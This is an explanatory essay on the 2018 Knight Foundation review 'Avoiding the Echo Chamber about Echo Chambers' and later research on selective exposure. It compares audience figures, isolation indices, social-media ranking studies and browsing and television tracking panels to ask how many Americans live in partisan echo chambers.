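# "Avoiding the echo chamber about echo chambers": the 2018 paper by Guess, Nyhan, Lyons and Reifler and the evidence since

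## What the paper claims and what it does not

Since the start of this century, writers on American politics have worried that people get their political news mostly from sources that agree with them, and that cable television, the internet and social media have made this easier. In *Avoiding the Echo Chamber about Echo Chambers*, the political scientists Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan, Benjamin Lyons and Jason Reifler checked that worry against existing studies of where and how Americans get news. The Knight Foundation, an American charity that funds journalism and research about it, published their review essay in February 2018. The researchers collected no new data. They concluded that claims about echo chambers "at most capture the experience of a minority of the public".

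Selective exposure means choosing news and opinion that agrees with one's existing political views. Nearly everyone does some of it. An echo chamber is the extreme case, in which a person's news or social contacts expose them almost only to views like their own. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that people attribute to personalised ranking by search engines or social media. Selective exposure can be common even if echo chambers are rare. For example, a woman who gets 70% of her news from her own side is choosing selectively but still meets the other side's views fairly often.

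Writers on the subject do not stick to these definitions. A literature review for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, found no clear consensus on exact definitions even among researchers. Weinberger (2017), in *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*, complained that the best-known critic of echo chambers never defines the term.

### The charge

That critic is Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose book *Republic.com* came out in 2001, with revised versions in 2007 and 2017. His core argument, in *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001), is that new technology gives people a growing power to filter what they see, ending in a "Daily Me", a news package whose reader has picked every component in advance. Newspapers and evening broadcasts, by contrast, showed people stories they would never have asked for. Sunstein thought a democracy needs these unchosen encounters, as well as experiences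 that most citizens share.

The harm Sunstein feared most was group polarization, in which like-minded people who discuss an issue tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. He gave two explanations. Most of the arguments a like-minded group hears favor one side, which pushes its members further in that direction. People also want the group to think well of them, so they shift toward its dominant position once they know what it is.

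Eli Pariser, an activist who later ran the website Upworthy, put more of the blame on software. He coined "filter bubble" in 2010, according to Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, and published a book of that name the next year. In MPR News' *The reason your feed became an echo chamber* (2016), he explained that most ranking algorithms aim to hold users' attention, so they show each user more of what that user already likes. He worried that people would end up not seeing what those who think differently see, "and in fact not even knowing that it exists".

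The 2016 presidential election made these ideas widespread. Just Security's *It's Not a Filter Bubble. It's a Filter Shroud* cited a Wired headline about filter bubbles destroying democracy, Bill Gates's remark that they were more of a problem than he had expected, and similar worries from Mark Zuckerberg and Barack Obama.

Sunstein was more careful than many who repeated him. In a March 2017 interview republished by Harvard Law School, the interviewer suggested that people were becoming more isolated from diverse opinion. Sunstein replied, "I wouldn't say that we are now more isolated from diversity," but added that many people like to isolate themselves and that this is a big problem. Weinberger also quotes him as writing that "my central claims are not empirical". A review of the data can therefore test only part of his case, the premise that a great many people isolate themselves from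 diverse opinion. It cannot test his view of what a democracy needs, or his claim that people grow more extreme if they talk only to their own side.

### The argument

Guess and colleagues acknowledge that people prefer news that matches their views. In controlled experiments, people tend to choose it over the alternative, especially when the news is about politics. The evidence that people actively avoid opposing news is weaker.

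*Echo chambers online?* (Garrett, 2009) shows the difference between seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement. Garrett recruited 727 readers of two partisan news sites and tracked their behaviour as they chose stories. Readers were more likely to look at a story that supported their opinions, but only marginally less likely to look at one that challenged those opinions. Readers of partisan sites ought to be among the most likely to avoid opposing views, so the weak effect is informative. People who seek agreement without avoiding disagreement will see more news that supports their opinions, but they will still see some that challenges them.

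An older explanation of why people choose congenial news comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people avoid opposing news because evidence against their beliefs makes them uncomfortable. Guess and colleagues think a different explanation fits the data better: people judge congenial news to be more credible. On that view, a conservative picks Fox News over MSNBC because he thinks Fox is more likely to be right.

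The two explanations predict different behaviour. If people choose stories to avoid discomfort, they should actively avoid opposing ones. If they choose by credibility, they should find opposing stories less attractive but still read them when they have a reason to, which is closer to what Garrett saw. His result doesn't settle the matter, since a person may find a source credible because it spares them discomfort, and the two explanations are then hard to distinguish.

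The four authors then turn from the news people prefer to the news they actually see, and find that a preference for congenial news has a limited effect. Openly partisan outlets reach few Americans, and even the best-known cable opinion shows draw a fraction of the audience of the network evening news. Most people see little political news of any kind and aren't interested enough in politics to be in an echo chamber. Many of them, in the words of the abstract that Nyhan posted on his website, "only pay attention to politics at critical moments, or hardly at all".

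This last point is a weaker reply to Sunstein than it first appears. His thought experiment about perfect filtering included a person who dislikes news and watches football in the morning and sitcoms at night. That person is not in an echo chamber, but he also lacks the unchosen encounters with public questions that Sunstein thought a democracy needs. If anything, evidence of widespread inattention makes that complaint look more pressing.

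Guess and colleagues accept that friends' endorsements and algorithmic rankings can influence what people read, but they describe the effects as smaller than many assume and dependent on circumstances. Of their claims, this was the most open to revision by later evidence, because outsiders could see little of the platforms' data. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) later used Facebook's data for 2020 in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*. They found that like-minded sources supplied most of what American users saw on Facebook, although political information and news made up only a small fraction of it.

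Guess, Nyhan, Lyons and Reifler argue that the strongest evidence for echo chambers comes from offline life. Friends, relatives and neighbours often share a person's politics, and people frequently encounter other views less among them than in the media. The abstract's wording is cautious (vulnerability "may instead be greatest" offline). Sunstein compared the internet with the general-interest newspaper, but an ordinary person's media use can look quite varied when compared with the people they talk to.

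### The concessions

Nyhan announced the paper under the heading "Debunking 'echo chamber' hype". In the milder abstract below it, the data "frequently contradict or at least complicate" the usual story. The abstract is the better guide to the paper, because Guess and his colleagues concede a good deal.

Guess, Nyhan, Lyons and Reifler first concede that some people do have one-sided news diets, and that these people are not representative of the public. A passage in Reason's *When an Echo Chamber Gets Worked Up About Echo Chambers* describes one-sided diets as far more common among people who know a lot about politics and are active in it. These people are also unusually visible, online and in public life.

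During the 2016 campaign, Nyhan wrote in *Relatively Few People Are Partisan News Consumers, but They're Influential* that most people learn about politics from fairly centrist outlets, but a small number of partisans, especially Republicans, consume a great deal of highly polarized news. He called this the paradox of echo chambers: few people live in them, but those few have outsized influence over the political system. If that is right, the number of people in echo chambers is a poor measure of the harm. A one-sided news diet among a few million activists could matter more than the same diet among a much larger number of people who rarely think about politics.

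Guess, Nyhan, Lyons and Reifler also concede that partisan media can spread falsehoods and hostility toward the other party even when their audiences are small. This does not require an echo chamber. A viewer who watches a partisan programme on Monday and the network news on Tuesday can still come away from the partisan programme with a false belief or a stronger dislike of the other party.

"At most a minority" sets an upper limit without giving a figure, and it would be true whether the actual share were 5% or 40%. Someone could accept the paper's whole argument and still think that partisan media are a serious problem, or that Americans are growing further apart for reasons that have little to do with the news they consume.

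### The title, and how the press took the paper

The paper's title is a playful reference to one of its arguments. Guess and colleagues think the echo-chamber story spread largely by repetition and has been "amplified and distorted in a kind of echo chamber effect". A likely reason is that political journalists and the people they write about mostly belong to the engaged minority, so a pattern common in their own circles looks to them like a national one.

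The Pew Research Center had earlier reported that the outlets people name as their main sources of political news correlate strongly with their politics, and many commentators concluded that Americans live in echo chambers. Nyhan responded with a New York Times column that asked whether the predictions of widespread echo chambers had come true. The commentators' inference looks too quick, because a person's main source is not their only one, and what people name in a survey may not match what they watch.

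A writer at Reason, a libertarian magazine, welcomed the 2018 paper. He had already panned Pariser's book in 2011, arguing that "personalized does not mean isolated". His example was a Methodist Democrat in South Baltimore who watches birds, follows basketball and loves Elvis. Online, that person may well meet fellow Methodists who vote Republican and fellow Democrats who have no interest in birds. This is a decent argument, though separate from any about news audiences, because it suggests that contact across political lines can come through interests that have nothing to do with politics. The writer did report the concession about the engaged minority, but he used it to explain why journalists overrate the problem and did not mention Nyhan's earlier worry that this minority has disproportionate power.

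*Contexts of Misinformation* (2019), a research review from the Social Science Research Council, drew almost the opposite emphasis from the paper. It found no academic consensus on whether most users are in echo chambers or filter bubbles, but said that some seem to be, and cited Guess and colleagues for the point that those users can be very vocal.

### A different kind of echo chamber

All of this treats an echo chamber as a matter of what people see. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objected to that in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, published in September 2018, some months after the Knight paper. He used "epistemic bubble" for a network that leaves out relevant voices, whether through software, friendship or habit, and reserved "echo chamber" for a community that teaches its members to distrust outsiders. By his definition, an echo chamber creates a large gap in trust between members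 and non-members by discrediting outsiders and inflating the authority of insiders. Members must also agree with a set of core beliefs, some of which justify that gap.

A bubble pops when someone inside it hears the information they have been missing, but an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense can survive that exposure and may even grow stronger from it. Suppose a leader tells followers that the mainstream press will attack the group with lies. When a critical article appears, the followers already have a reason to dismiss it, and they trust the leader more because he predicted the attack.

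Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a Washington pizzeria hid a child-trafficking ring. One believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of the online forum where the theory had grown saw this contrary evidence, but they decided that he was a paid actor and counted the evidence as further proof of the theory.

Nguyen therefore criticized a run of studies that found people's exposure to media from both sides fairly mixed and concluded that filter bubbles and echo chambers are both overblown. He singled out James Nelson and James Webster, who had found liberals and conservatives visiting the same sites for comparable amounts of time, and an article by Seth Flaxman and two co-authors on online news reading. He argued that such data are evidence only against bubbles. He does not discuss the Knight paper, but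 it cites both studies, and his objection applies to it too, because a mixed news diet would not rule out an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense.

This objection does less damage than it might, because Guess, Nyhan, Lyons and Reifler were answering a charge that other people had framed. Nguyen himself reads Sunstein and Pariser as writing almost entirely about bubbles, and he does not dispute the exposure data on bubbles. He also offers no count of his own. He thinks at least one vast partisan echo chamber probably exists in American politics, and he relies on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of Rush Limbaugh's radio audience and other conservative media, though he admits the study was a decade old. It is also hard to see how the many people who pay little attention to politics could belong to a community that demands agreement on core political beliefs.

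The objection applies to the engaged minority, for whom the choice of definition changes the remedy. Sunstein, in another interview with Harvard Law School, suggested that Facebook could offer a button for opposing viewpoints. That might help someone in a bubble. Nguyen expects it to be useless or worse for someone in his kind of echo chamber, and he points to Limbaugh's listeners, whose beliefs survived frequent contact with contrary views.

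Nguyen's definition also fits awkwardly with the paper's own explanation of selective exposure. If people choose congenial news because they find it more credible, then a gap in trust already affects ordinary news habits. Trusting one's own side's newspaper a little more than the other side's falls well short of what Nguyen describes. But to learn how far short, especially among heavy consumers of partisan news, researchers would have to ask people what they believe about the outlets they visit, because a record of visits doesn't show this.

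## Surveys, choice experiments and audience figures available in 2018

Guess, Nyhan, Lyons and Reifler had to reconcile two sets of results. Republicans and Democrats tend to pick different outlets when asked where they get their news or given a choice of stories in an experiment. However, audience measurements and browsing records show that most people's news diets are mixed and fairly centrist. The four authors gave more weight to measured behaviour, and much of their case depends on whether that was the right choice.

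Some surveys also suggest mixed news diets, so the split is not absolute. The News Literacy Project's *Most Americans mix it up when it comes to news consumption* cites a 2017 Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans said they got a mix of liberal and conservative news. But respondents decided for themselves which outlets were liberal or conservative, so two people with identical habits could give different answers.

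### A choice of headlines

Iyengar and Hahn ran one of the clearest choice experiments in *Red Media, Blue Media* (2009). In spring 2006 they showed 1,023 registered voters sets of four current headlines and asked which report each person wanted to read. For 772 of them, each headline carried the logo of Fox News, CNN, the public radio network NPR or the BBC, assigned at random, so the same story might appear as a Fox report to one person and a CNN report to another. The other 251 saw no logos. Everyone made six choices, one each on politics, the Iraq war, race relations, crime, travel and sport.

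Republicans picked a given story with a CNN or NPR logo only about 10% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if they had picked at random among the four stories and a "Can't Say" box. The Fox logo nearly doubled the rate at which Republicans chose travel and sports stories, where they had little obvious reason to expect a political slant. Democrats avoided Fox about as strongly as Republicans avoided CNN and NPR, but they had no favourite among the other three sources. People more interested in politics were more selective about race relations and Iraq, but not clearly so on the other subjects.

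The logos were assigned at random, so the headlines can't explain the difference. Iyengar and Hahn predicted that people would increasingly wall themselves off from news they disliked, leaving the electorate less informed and more polarized. The design gives Guess and colleagues some grounds for doubting that forecast. Participants had to choose a news story or select "Can't Say", whereas at home most people can watch a film instead. They could also choose only one story per screen, so the results can't distinguish someone who would have read the Fox story first and the CNN story second from someone who would never read CNN. The experiment also left out everyday influences on what news people see, such as habit, links from friends and a television already on in the room.

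Guess and colleagues also distrust what people report about their own news habits. People forget what they watched, and a loyal Republican may name Fox because he identifies with it. Good evidence shows that people exaggerate how much news they read. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, note that 39% of adults in a 2012 Pew survey claimed to have read online news the previous day, while researchers who recorded actual browsing tended to find much less. But this doesn't show whether people also exaggerate the slant of their news. To check that, researchers need survey answers and browsing records from the same people, which Guess had in a tracking study that was still a working paper in 2018.

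### Audience sizes

The simplest behavioural evidence is the size of partisan outlets' audiences. Guess and colleagues report that in 2017 Fox News and MSNBC averaged one to two million viewers, while about 24 million people watched the network evening news. Breitbart, the right-wing website, had about 10 million visitors a month, compared with 70 to 100 million each for the Washington Post and the New York Times. About 67% of adults got at least some news from social media, but only about 20% did so regularly.

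Comparing 24 million with one or two million exaggerates the gap in reach, because a channel's average audience is the number of people watching at a typical moment. If a channel has one million viewers at every moment of a three-hour evening, and each viewer stays for half an hour, six million people will have watched by the end of the night. The monthly total will be higher still if different people watch on different nights. A network newscast lasts only half an hour, so its average audience is close to the number who watched that evening.

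The average audience can be much smaller than the number of people who watch regularly. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, found that about 15% of Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month. That would be roughly 38 million adults. Eight hours is about 1% of a month, so if 38 million people each watched exactly eight hours, they would add only about 400,000 viewers to the channels' combined round-the-clock average.

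Monthly visitor counts err in the opposite direction, overstating a site's regular readership because they include everyone who followed a single link and left. They also vary widely between sources and over time. *Breitbart News Network by the Numbers* (24/7 Wall St., 2017) reports that Breitbart claimed 45 million monthly visitors for January 2017. *The rise and fall of Breitbart* (Woolf, 2019) cites just over 17 million for the start of 2017 and less than 5 million by May 2019. Even Breitbart's own figure is well below those of the two newspapers, so the comparison still holds.

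However, Breitbart's traffic is a poor measure of the audience for all partisan news online. According to MediaShift (2018), FoxNews.com had more than 313 million visits in December 2017, almost four times Breitbart's total and more than the next 19 conservative sites combined. Guess and colleagues could still say that mainstream sites dominate, but by a smaller margin than the Breitbart figure suggests.

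The bigger problem with audience totals is that they don't show how much audiences overlap. The totals would be the same whether Fox's viewers also watched the network news or never did.

### The isolation index

In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2010), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measure the overlap between the outlets conservatives and liberals use with an isolation index borrowed from research on racial segregation. They first calculate each outlet's conservative share, which is the percentage of conservatives among visitors who call themselves conservative or liberal. A person's conservative exposure is the average of those shares across the outlets she visits. The isolation index is the average exposure of conservatives minus the average exposure of liberals. It is zero if both groups use the same outlets in the same proportions and 100 percentage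 points if they share none.

Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives visit two sites, and everyone makes the same number of visits. If each side makes 60% of its visits to its preferred site, one site's audience is 60% conservative and the other's is 40%. The average conservative's exposure is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52%, and the average liberal's is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40, or 48%, so the index is 4 points. If that share rises to 90%, the exposures are 82% and 18%, and the index is 64 points.

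In this example the index equals (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of visits each side makes to its preferred site. Because of the square, the index can be small even when each side noticeably prefers one site. The table gives the final index values from Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), each next to the value of *p* that would produce it in the two-site example.

| Source of news or contact | Isolation index (points) | Equivalent *p* with two sites |
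|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 | 57% |
| Cable television news | 3.3 | 59% |
| Magazines | 4.7 | 61% |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 | 61% |
| Online news | 7.5 | 64% |
| National newspapers | 10.4 | 66% |
| Voluntary associations | 14.5 | 69% |
| Work | 16.8 | 70% |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 | 72% |
| Family | 24.3 | 75% |
| People one trusts | 30.3 | 78% |
| People one discusses politics with | 39.4 | 81% |

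Online news, measured in 2009, was more segregated than most older media but less so than national newspapers. The average conservative's exposure was 60.6%, about what a person would get by reading only USA Today's website, and the average liberal's was 53.1%, about what a person would get by reading only CNN's website. In a summary of the work, Gentzkow estimated that removing the internet would lower the index for all media combined only from 5.1 to 4.1.

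The index is an average, so it can easily hide a small isolated group. In the two-site example, if 5% of each side never leave their own site while everyone else divides their visits evenly, the index is only a quarter of a point, even though one person in twenty is in a perfect echo chamber. A low index is therefore good evidence about most people but weak evidence about the engaged minority that Guess and colleagues concede may be in trouble.

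Gentzkow and Shapiro also looked at the extremes. They found that someone who got all her online news from the New York Times would have had a more liberal news diet than 95% of online news readers, and someone who used only FoxNews.com would have had a more conservative one than 99%. Visitors to Rush Limbaugh's site were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times, and visitors to the liberal site ThinkProgress were more likely to have visited FoxNews.com. This is probably largely because heavy readers visit more sites of every kind, but it is still evidence against the idea that people who visit extreme sites see only extreme sites.

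The low value for cable, 3.3, looks odd given the reputations of Fox and MSNBC. The data come from 2007 and 2008, and the result depends on the choice of measure. Cable is slightly more segregated than the internet on another standard index, the share of visits that would have to move for every outlet to have the same political mix. The 3.3 is therefore weak evidence that cable news is harmless.

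### Face-to-face contact

The lower half of the table is the main support for the claim that the strongest echo chambers are offline, but it should be read with caution because Gentzkow and Shapiro measured personal contact differently from website visits. Website visitors described their own politics. For family, work, neighbourhoods, associations and trusted friends, a 2006 survey asked people how many of their acquaintances they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. That leaves out moderates and anyone who keeps quiet about politics, and people may guess wrong about the rest.

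These choices affect the size of the gap. When Gentzkow and Shapiro instead treated each person's acquaintances as the sample and measured their exposure to one another, the value for trusted people fell from 30.3 to 17.4 and the value for work from 16.8 to 9.1. When they included people who call themselves "middle of the road", online news fell from 7.5 to about 5 and political discussion from 39.4 to about 35. Online news remained lower in each case, so the ranking looks sound, but the exact distances in the table aren't very reliable.

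Conversation can also carry partisan news to people who never watch it. The political scientists James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain tested this in *No Need to Watch* (2018). They showed some participants clips from partisan television, then had them discuss the subject with others who had not seen the clips. The non-watchers' opinions moved towards the programme's position, and the effect depended on whether the group's members all belonged to one party or were mixed.

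If like-minded conversation shifts opinions, as this experiment suggests, then offline networks deserve the attention that Guess and colleagues give them in the Knight paper. But their point about the small audience of partisan television becomes less reassuring, since those viewers go on to talk to their families and friends. The researchers brought people together and gave them something to discuss, so the experiment doesn't establish how often such conversations happen unprompted.

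### Search engines and social media

Gentzkow and Shapiro's online data end in 2009, before Facebook became a major route to news. Flaxman and colleagues used records from spring 2013. They started with 1.2 million Americans who had agreed to share their browsing through a Microsoft toolbar and kept the 50,383 who had read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces in three months. Only 4% met that fairly modest standard. Some of the rest surely got their news from television or on other devices, but the figure fits the claim that most people pay little attention to the news.

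Flaxman and colleagues estimated what fraction of each outlet's readers had voted Republican, and scored each user by the outlets they read. They measured how far apart two randomly chosen users' scores were. For ordinary news reports, the distance was 0.11 for direct visits to a news site and 0.12 for visits through search or social media. For opinion pieces, it was 0.13 for direct visits, 0.17 for social media and 0.20 for search. A distance of 0.20 is roughly the gap between Fox News and the liberal site Daily Kos.

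Search and social media also brought users more articles from the side they usually avoided. The two findings are compatible. For example, a reader might read only CNN (0.42) when she goes directly to news sites, but open nine articles from the more liberal Huffington Post (0.35) and one from Fox News (0.59) through search. The average for her search reading would be about 0.37, which is further from the typical conservative's than her CNN score, even though it includes an article from Fox.

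Neither effect influenced total reading much. Opinion pieces made up only 6% of the news these users read, and the users reached 79% of ordinary news reports by going directly to an outlet. Only about one in 300 clicks out of Facebook led to a substantive news article.

Another of their results fits less well with the idea of a mixed diet. Among users who leaned left or right, less than 5% of the partisan articles they read came from the opposing side, and 78% of all users got most of their news from a single publication. The 5% figure leaves out centrist outlets such as Yahoo News and USA Today, so it does not mean that 95% of these people's reading came from their own side. It also depends on classifying outlets by where their readers live. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram counts as right-leaning because it serves a historically conservative area, though someone who reads it as the local paper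 may not think of it as partisan. Even with these limits, most active readers rarely opened an article from an outlet on the other side, and their diets were moderate mainly because they favoured moderate outlets.

The best evidence about Facebook available in 2018 came from the company's own researchers. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They separated three influences on the news a person saw: what friends shared, what Facebook's ranking displayed and what the user clicked.

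Friends made the largest difference. If users had received news from random people on Facebook, about 45% of what liberals saw and 40% of what conservatives saw would have been cross-cutting. Among the stories their friends shared, the figures were 24% and 35%. Ranking then reduced the cross-cutting stories by about 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives, and users' choices of what to click reduced them by a further 6% and 17%.

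Bakshy and his co-authors concluded that individual choice mattered more than the algorithm. That is true for conservatives, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. The two effects are also hard to separate, because ranking depends partly on what people clicked before. And the study covered only users who state their politics on their profiles, a small and unusual group. Still, it makes it hard to blame ranking alone for one-sided feeds in that period, which is close to what Guess and colleagues concluded.

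### How the definition changes the answer

Later researchers disagree about whether echo chambers exist on social media. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined 129 peer-reviewed quantitative studies published up to the end of 2023. They classed 76 as supporting the existence of echo chambers, 27 as mixed and 26 as offering little or no support.

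The results varied with definition and method. Many researchers define an echo chamber by homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, and map who follows or retweets whom. They usually find echo chambers, while researchers who look at the content people see across all their media usually find few. A retweet often signals approval, so a map of retweets can look deeply divided even if users read plenty that they would never retweet. One team found that reposting on the Chinese platform Weibo promoted polarization while commenting fostered consensus.

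Hartmann and colleagues report the reverse of the pattern in the Knight paper. In their review, studies of recorded behaviour tend to support the idea that echo chambers exist, and surveys tend to challenge it. This is probably because most of the recorded behaviour in the review comes from a single platform, often Twitter, whereas many of the surveys asked about everything a person reads and watches. Guess and colleagues used behavioural records that covered many outlets. A person can have a one-sided Twitter feed and a mixed news diet, so both sets of researchers may be right about what they measured.

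The count of 76 to 26 is therefore a poor guide to how many people live in echo chambers. It weights every study equally, and journals may prefer positive results. Hartmann and colleagues also left "selective exposure" out of their search terms, because including such terms returned more than 10,000 results. They excluded research that was not about social media, so the count omits work like Gentzkow and Shapiro's.

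The studies in the review also disagree about politically engaged people, the group that worries Guess and colleagues most. Elizabeth Dubois and her co-authors surveyed people about all their media use and found that those who were more politically involved were less likely to be in an echo chamber. Several teams that analysed social media networks found that the most engaged users were more likely to be in one.

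## Tracking what individuals read and watch

To see how much the audiences of different outlets overlap, researchers pay volunteers to let software record what they read or watch, and survey them about their politics. Guess did this for his tracking study, and other teams have since collected many more records like these.

### How a news diet gets a score

Most of the records come from two companies. The polling firm YouGov invites members of its survey panel to install a program that logs each web page they visit. Nielsen, which measures audiences, attaches a box to every television in a household and installs software on the desktop computers there. The box logs which programme is on each minute, and people press a button to show who is watching.

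People who volunteer to be tracked may not be typical. In *Partisan selective exposure in online news consumption*, Peterson, Goel and Iyengar (2019) report that only 14% of the people who finished their first survey installed the program. Those who did were slightly more interested in politics than the rest.

Researchers then need a political score for each site, which they usually base on its audience. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, Guess used the average ideology of the Facebook users who shared a site's content in an early version of his study. The score for a person's media diet is the average for the sites they visit, so someone who splits their visits evenly between a left-leaning site and an equally right-leaning one gets a centrist score.

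An audience score measures who visits a site, not what it publishes. In Peterson and colleagues' panel, Republicans made 71% of the page views at FoxNews.com and 27% of those at the New York Times. But the researchers paid people to rate election articles from 1 (clearly favouring Democrats) to 5 (clearly favouring Republicans). Fox averaged 3.2 and the Times 2.6. The raters often disagreed about whether an article was neutral, so these averages are rough. Still, two people with very different diet scores may have read fairly similar reports.

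### Guess's two panels

In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021), Guess used browsing records from 2015 and 2016 and found that most people in both parties had fairly moderate media diets. About a quarter of those diets came from mainstream news sites and portals such as Yahoo.

He also measured how far the two parties' diets overlapped. If the spread of Democrats' diet scores is drawn as one curve and Republicans' as another, each enclosing the same area, the overlap is the share of that area lying under both curves. It was nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016. If the parties were the same size, someone who knew only a person's diet score could guess their party correctly at most about 68% of the time in 2015 and 75% in 2016, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

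The exception was a small group of partisans who accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites. Guess later estimated in Princeton Alumni Weekly that perhaps 10% of social media users are in ideologically isolated bubbles. He suspects that much of the engagement with publishers' work comes from a small group returning to the same items, which gives publishers a reason to produce more of them. If he is right, this group also affects what publishers offer everyone else.

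### More separation in the 2016 campaign

Peterson and colleagues tracked 1,076 people from the start of August 2016 to election day. News sites made up only 4% of their visits, which fits the 2018 paper's description of an inattentive public. But the isolation index for visits to news sites was 21 points, three times the 7 points that the same method gave for 2009. For stories about the presidential election, it was 33 points.

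These numbers weaken the 2018 paper's claim that the strongest echo chambers are offline. When Peterson and colleagues grouped people by ideology instead of party, the online index was 24 points, about the same as Gentzkow and Shapiro's figure for families. The claim could still be true, because families and friendships may have become more one-sided since the 2006 survey behind that figure, but the old comparison is no longer good evidence for it.

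Tyler, Grimmer and Iyengar (2022), in *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars*, studied about a thousand people over nearly the same 99 days as Peterson, so the two sets of results are probably not independent. They found that Republicans and Democrats both got most of their news from two kinds of site. Some were partisan sources that the other party almost never visited, such as Fox News and Breitbart for Republicans and the Huffington Post and the New York Times for Democrats. The others were the portals Yahoo, MSN and AOL, which people visit mostly for email, games and celebrity gossip. Most of the overlap between the parties was on these portals rather than on centrist political outlets.

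Whether this is bad news depends on whether the concern is what people choose to read or what they come across. A Republican who reads a Yahoo headline on her way to check her email has had the sort of unplanned encounter that Sunstein valued in newspapers, even though she didn't choose a balanced mix of news. It also seems too harsh to group the New York Times with the Huffington Post, since Peterson's raters placed the Times's election coverage close to USA Today's.

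Tyler and colleagues also found that people read more political news when it is bad for the other party. Republicans read far more than expected after the FBI reopened its investigation into Hillary Clinton in late October. Democrats did the same after the release of a tape of Donald Trump boasting about unwanted sexual advances. The presidential debates produced no such difference.

Much of the gap between these results and Guess's arises because Guess's overlap measure is based on people, while the isolation index is based on visits. Suppose each party has 100 members. In both parties, 90 people make ten visits each to a portal that both parties use, and the other ten make 100 visits each to a site that only their own party uses. The parties' diets overlap by 90%, because 90 of the 100 people in each party have the same diet. But more than half of all visits go to one-party sites, so the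 isolation index is 53 points. Peterson and colleagues counted at most one visit to a site per person per day, which reduces the extra weight of heavy readers but doesn't remove it.

The results also depend on the subject and timing. Counting only election news instead of all news adds 12 points to the index. On the measure Flaxman and colleagues used, separation between readers rose from 0.11 in spring 2013 to 0.25 by the 2016 campaign. The overlap Guess measured also fell between 2015 and 2016. Since all the higher figures come from one bitter presidential campaign, we can't tell from them how much of the increase lasted.

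Guess, Nyhan, Lyons and Reifler asked in 2018 how many people live in echo chambers, and counting people answers that question better than counting visits. Visit counts are more useful for understanding what publishers have an incentive to produce.

### Television

In *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) studied web news alongside television, which most online studies leave out. They used Nielsen's panels from January 2016 to December 2019, which averaged about 85,000 television viewers and 60,000 web users a month. They called a person partisan-segregated on television or the web in a given month if more than half of their news time on that medium went to outlets on one political side.

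For television, their lenient list of partisan sources includes Fox on the right and MSNBC and CNN on the left. Online, it includes sites further left than the Guardian's or further right than FoxNews.com. By this standard, an average of 17.1% of American adults were partisan-segregated through television over the four years, and 4.2% through the web. The television figure peaked at 23% in November 2016.

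Muise and colleagues then tried stricter definitions. They raised the threshold from 50% of a person's news time to 75%. They also shortened the list of partisan sources by dropping CNN and, online, counting only sites further left than Slate or further right than Breitbart. The table adds together their figures for the left and the right.

| Share of news time required | List of partisan sources | Television | Web |
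|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Lenient | 17.1% | 4.2% |
| At least 75% | Lenient | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| More than 50% | Strict | 12.0% | 1.8% |
| At least 75% | Strict | 8.6% | 1.0% |

Television is ahead on every definition, by a factor of four to nine. The split between left and right is much less stable. With CNN on the list, 8.7% of adults were segregated to the left and 8.4% to the right. Without CNN, the left's share drops to 3.6%, so whether about one American adult in twenty counts as segregated depends on how one classifies that channel.

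The web figures may be somewhat low because "more partisan than" FoxNews.com, taken literally, excludes Fox's website, which had far more traffic than any other conservative site. The television figures, by contrast, include the Fox channel.

One-sided web diets rarely lasted. Of the people with a left-leaning one, 20.6% still had it the next month and 1.9% after six months. For right-leaning web diets, the figures were 29.1% and 6.3%. On television, about 20% of left-leaning diets and 30% of right-leaning ones lasted six months. Muise and colleagues took a quarter of 17% and concluded that long-lasting echo chambers include only about 4% of the population.

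That 4% is probably too low. The survival rates start from the first month in which a person qualifies, so they are heavily influenced by people who qualify only briefly. The 17% counts everyone who qualifies in a given month, and long stayers accumulate in that group. Suppose ten people start a one-sided diet every month, and nine drop it after a month and one after a year. At any time the group will contain nine short stayers and twelve long stayers, even though only one starter in ten stays long. The cutoff is also strict, so a viewer whose Fox share slips from 55% to 49% for one month counts as having left.

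Most people who mainly watched Fox for television news watched hardly any other television news, and those who mainly watched MSNBC added little except CNN. People who favoured one of these three channels made up 21% of the population but accounted for 64% of television news minutes. People with postgraduate degrees were more than twice as likely to be partisan-segregated through television as people with no education beyond high school, which fits the 2018 paper's point about the politically engaged.

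The 2018 paper's "at most a minority" claim still holds, since even 23% is a minority and the most common television diet was centrist. Its treatment of the cable news audience as small holds up less well, because 17% of adults is roughly 43 million people, far more than the paper's average-audience figures for Fox and MSNBC suggest. Muise and colleagues also found that the partisan television audience grew while the total audience for television news shrank. But this partisan audience formed without personalised ranking, which supports the 2018 paper's case for doubting that algorithms are to blame.

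Muise and colleagues analysed the two panels separately, so they couldn't tell whether Fox viewers read something different online. Yang and González-Bailón (2025), in *More platforms, less attention to news*, followed about 55,000 people who belonged to both panels and added their YouTube viewing. About 80% watched some television news, fewer than half visited a news site and about 5% watched news on YouTube. Only about 10% used all three, and they tended to be older, better educated and male. People who spent more time on news in one place generally spent more time on it in the others, so the web mostly gave extra news to people who already followed it.

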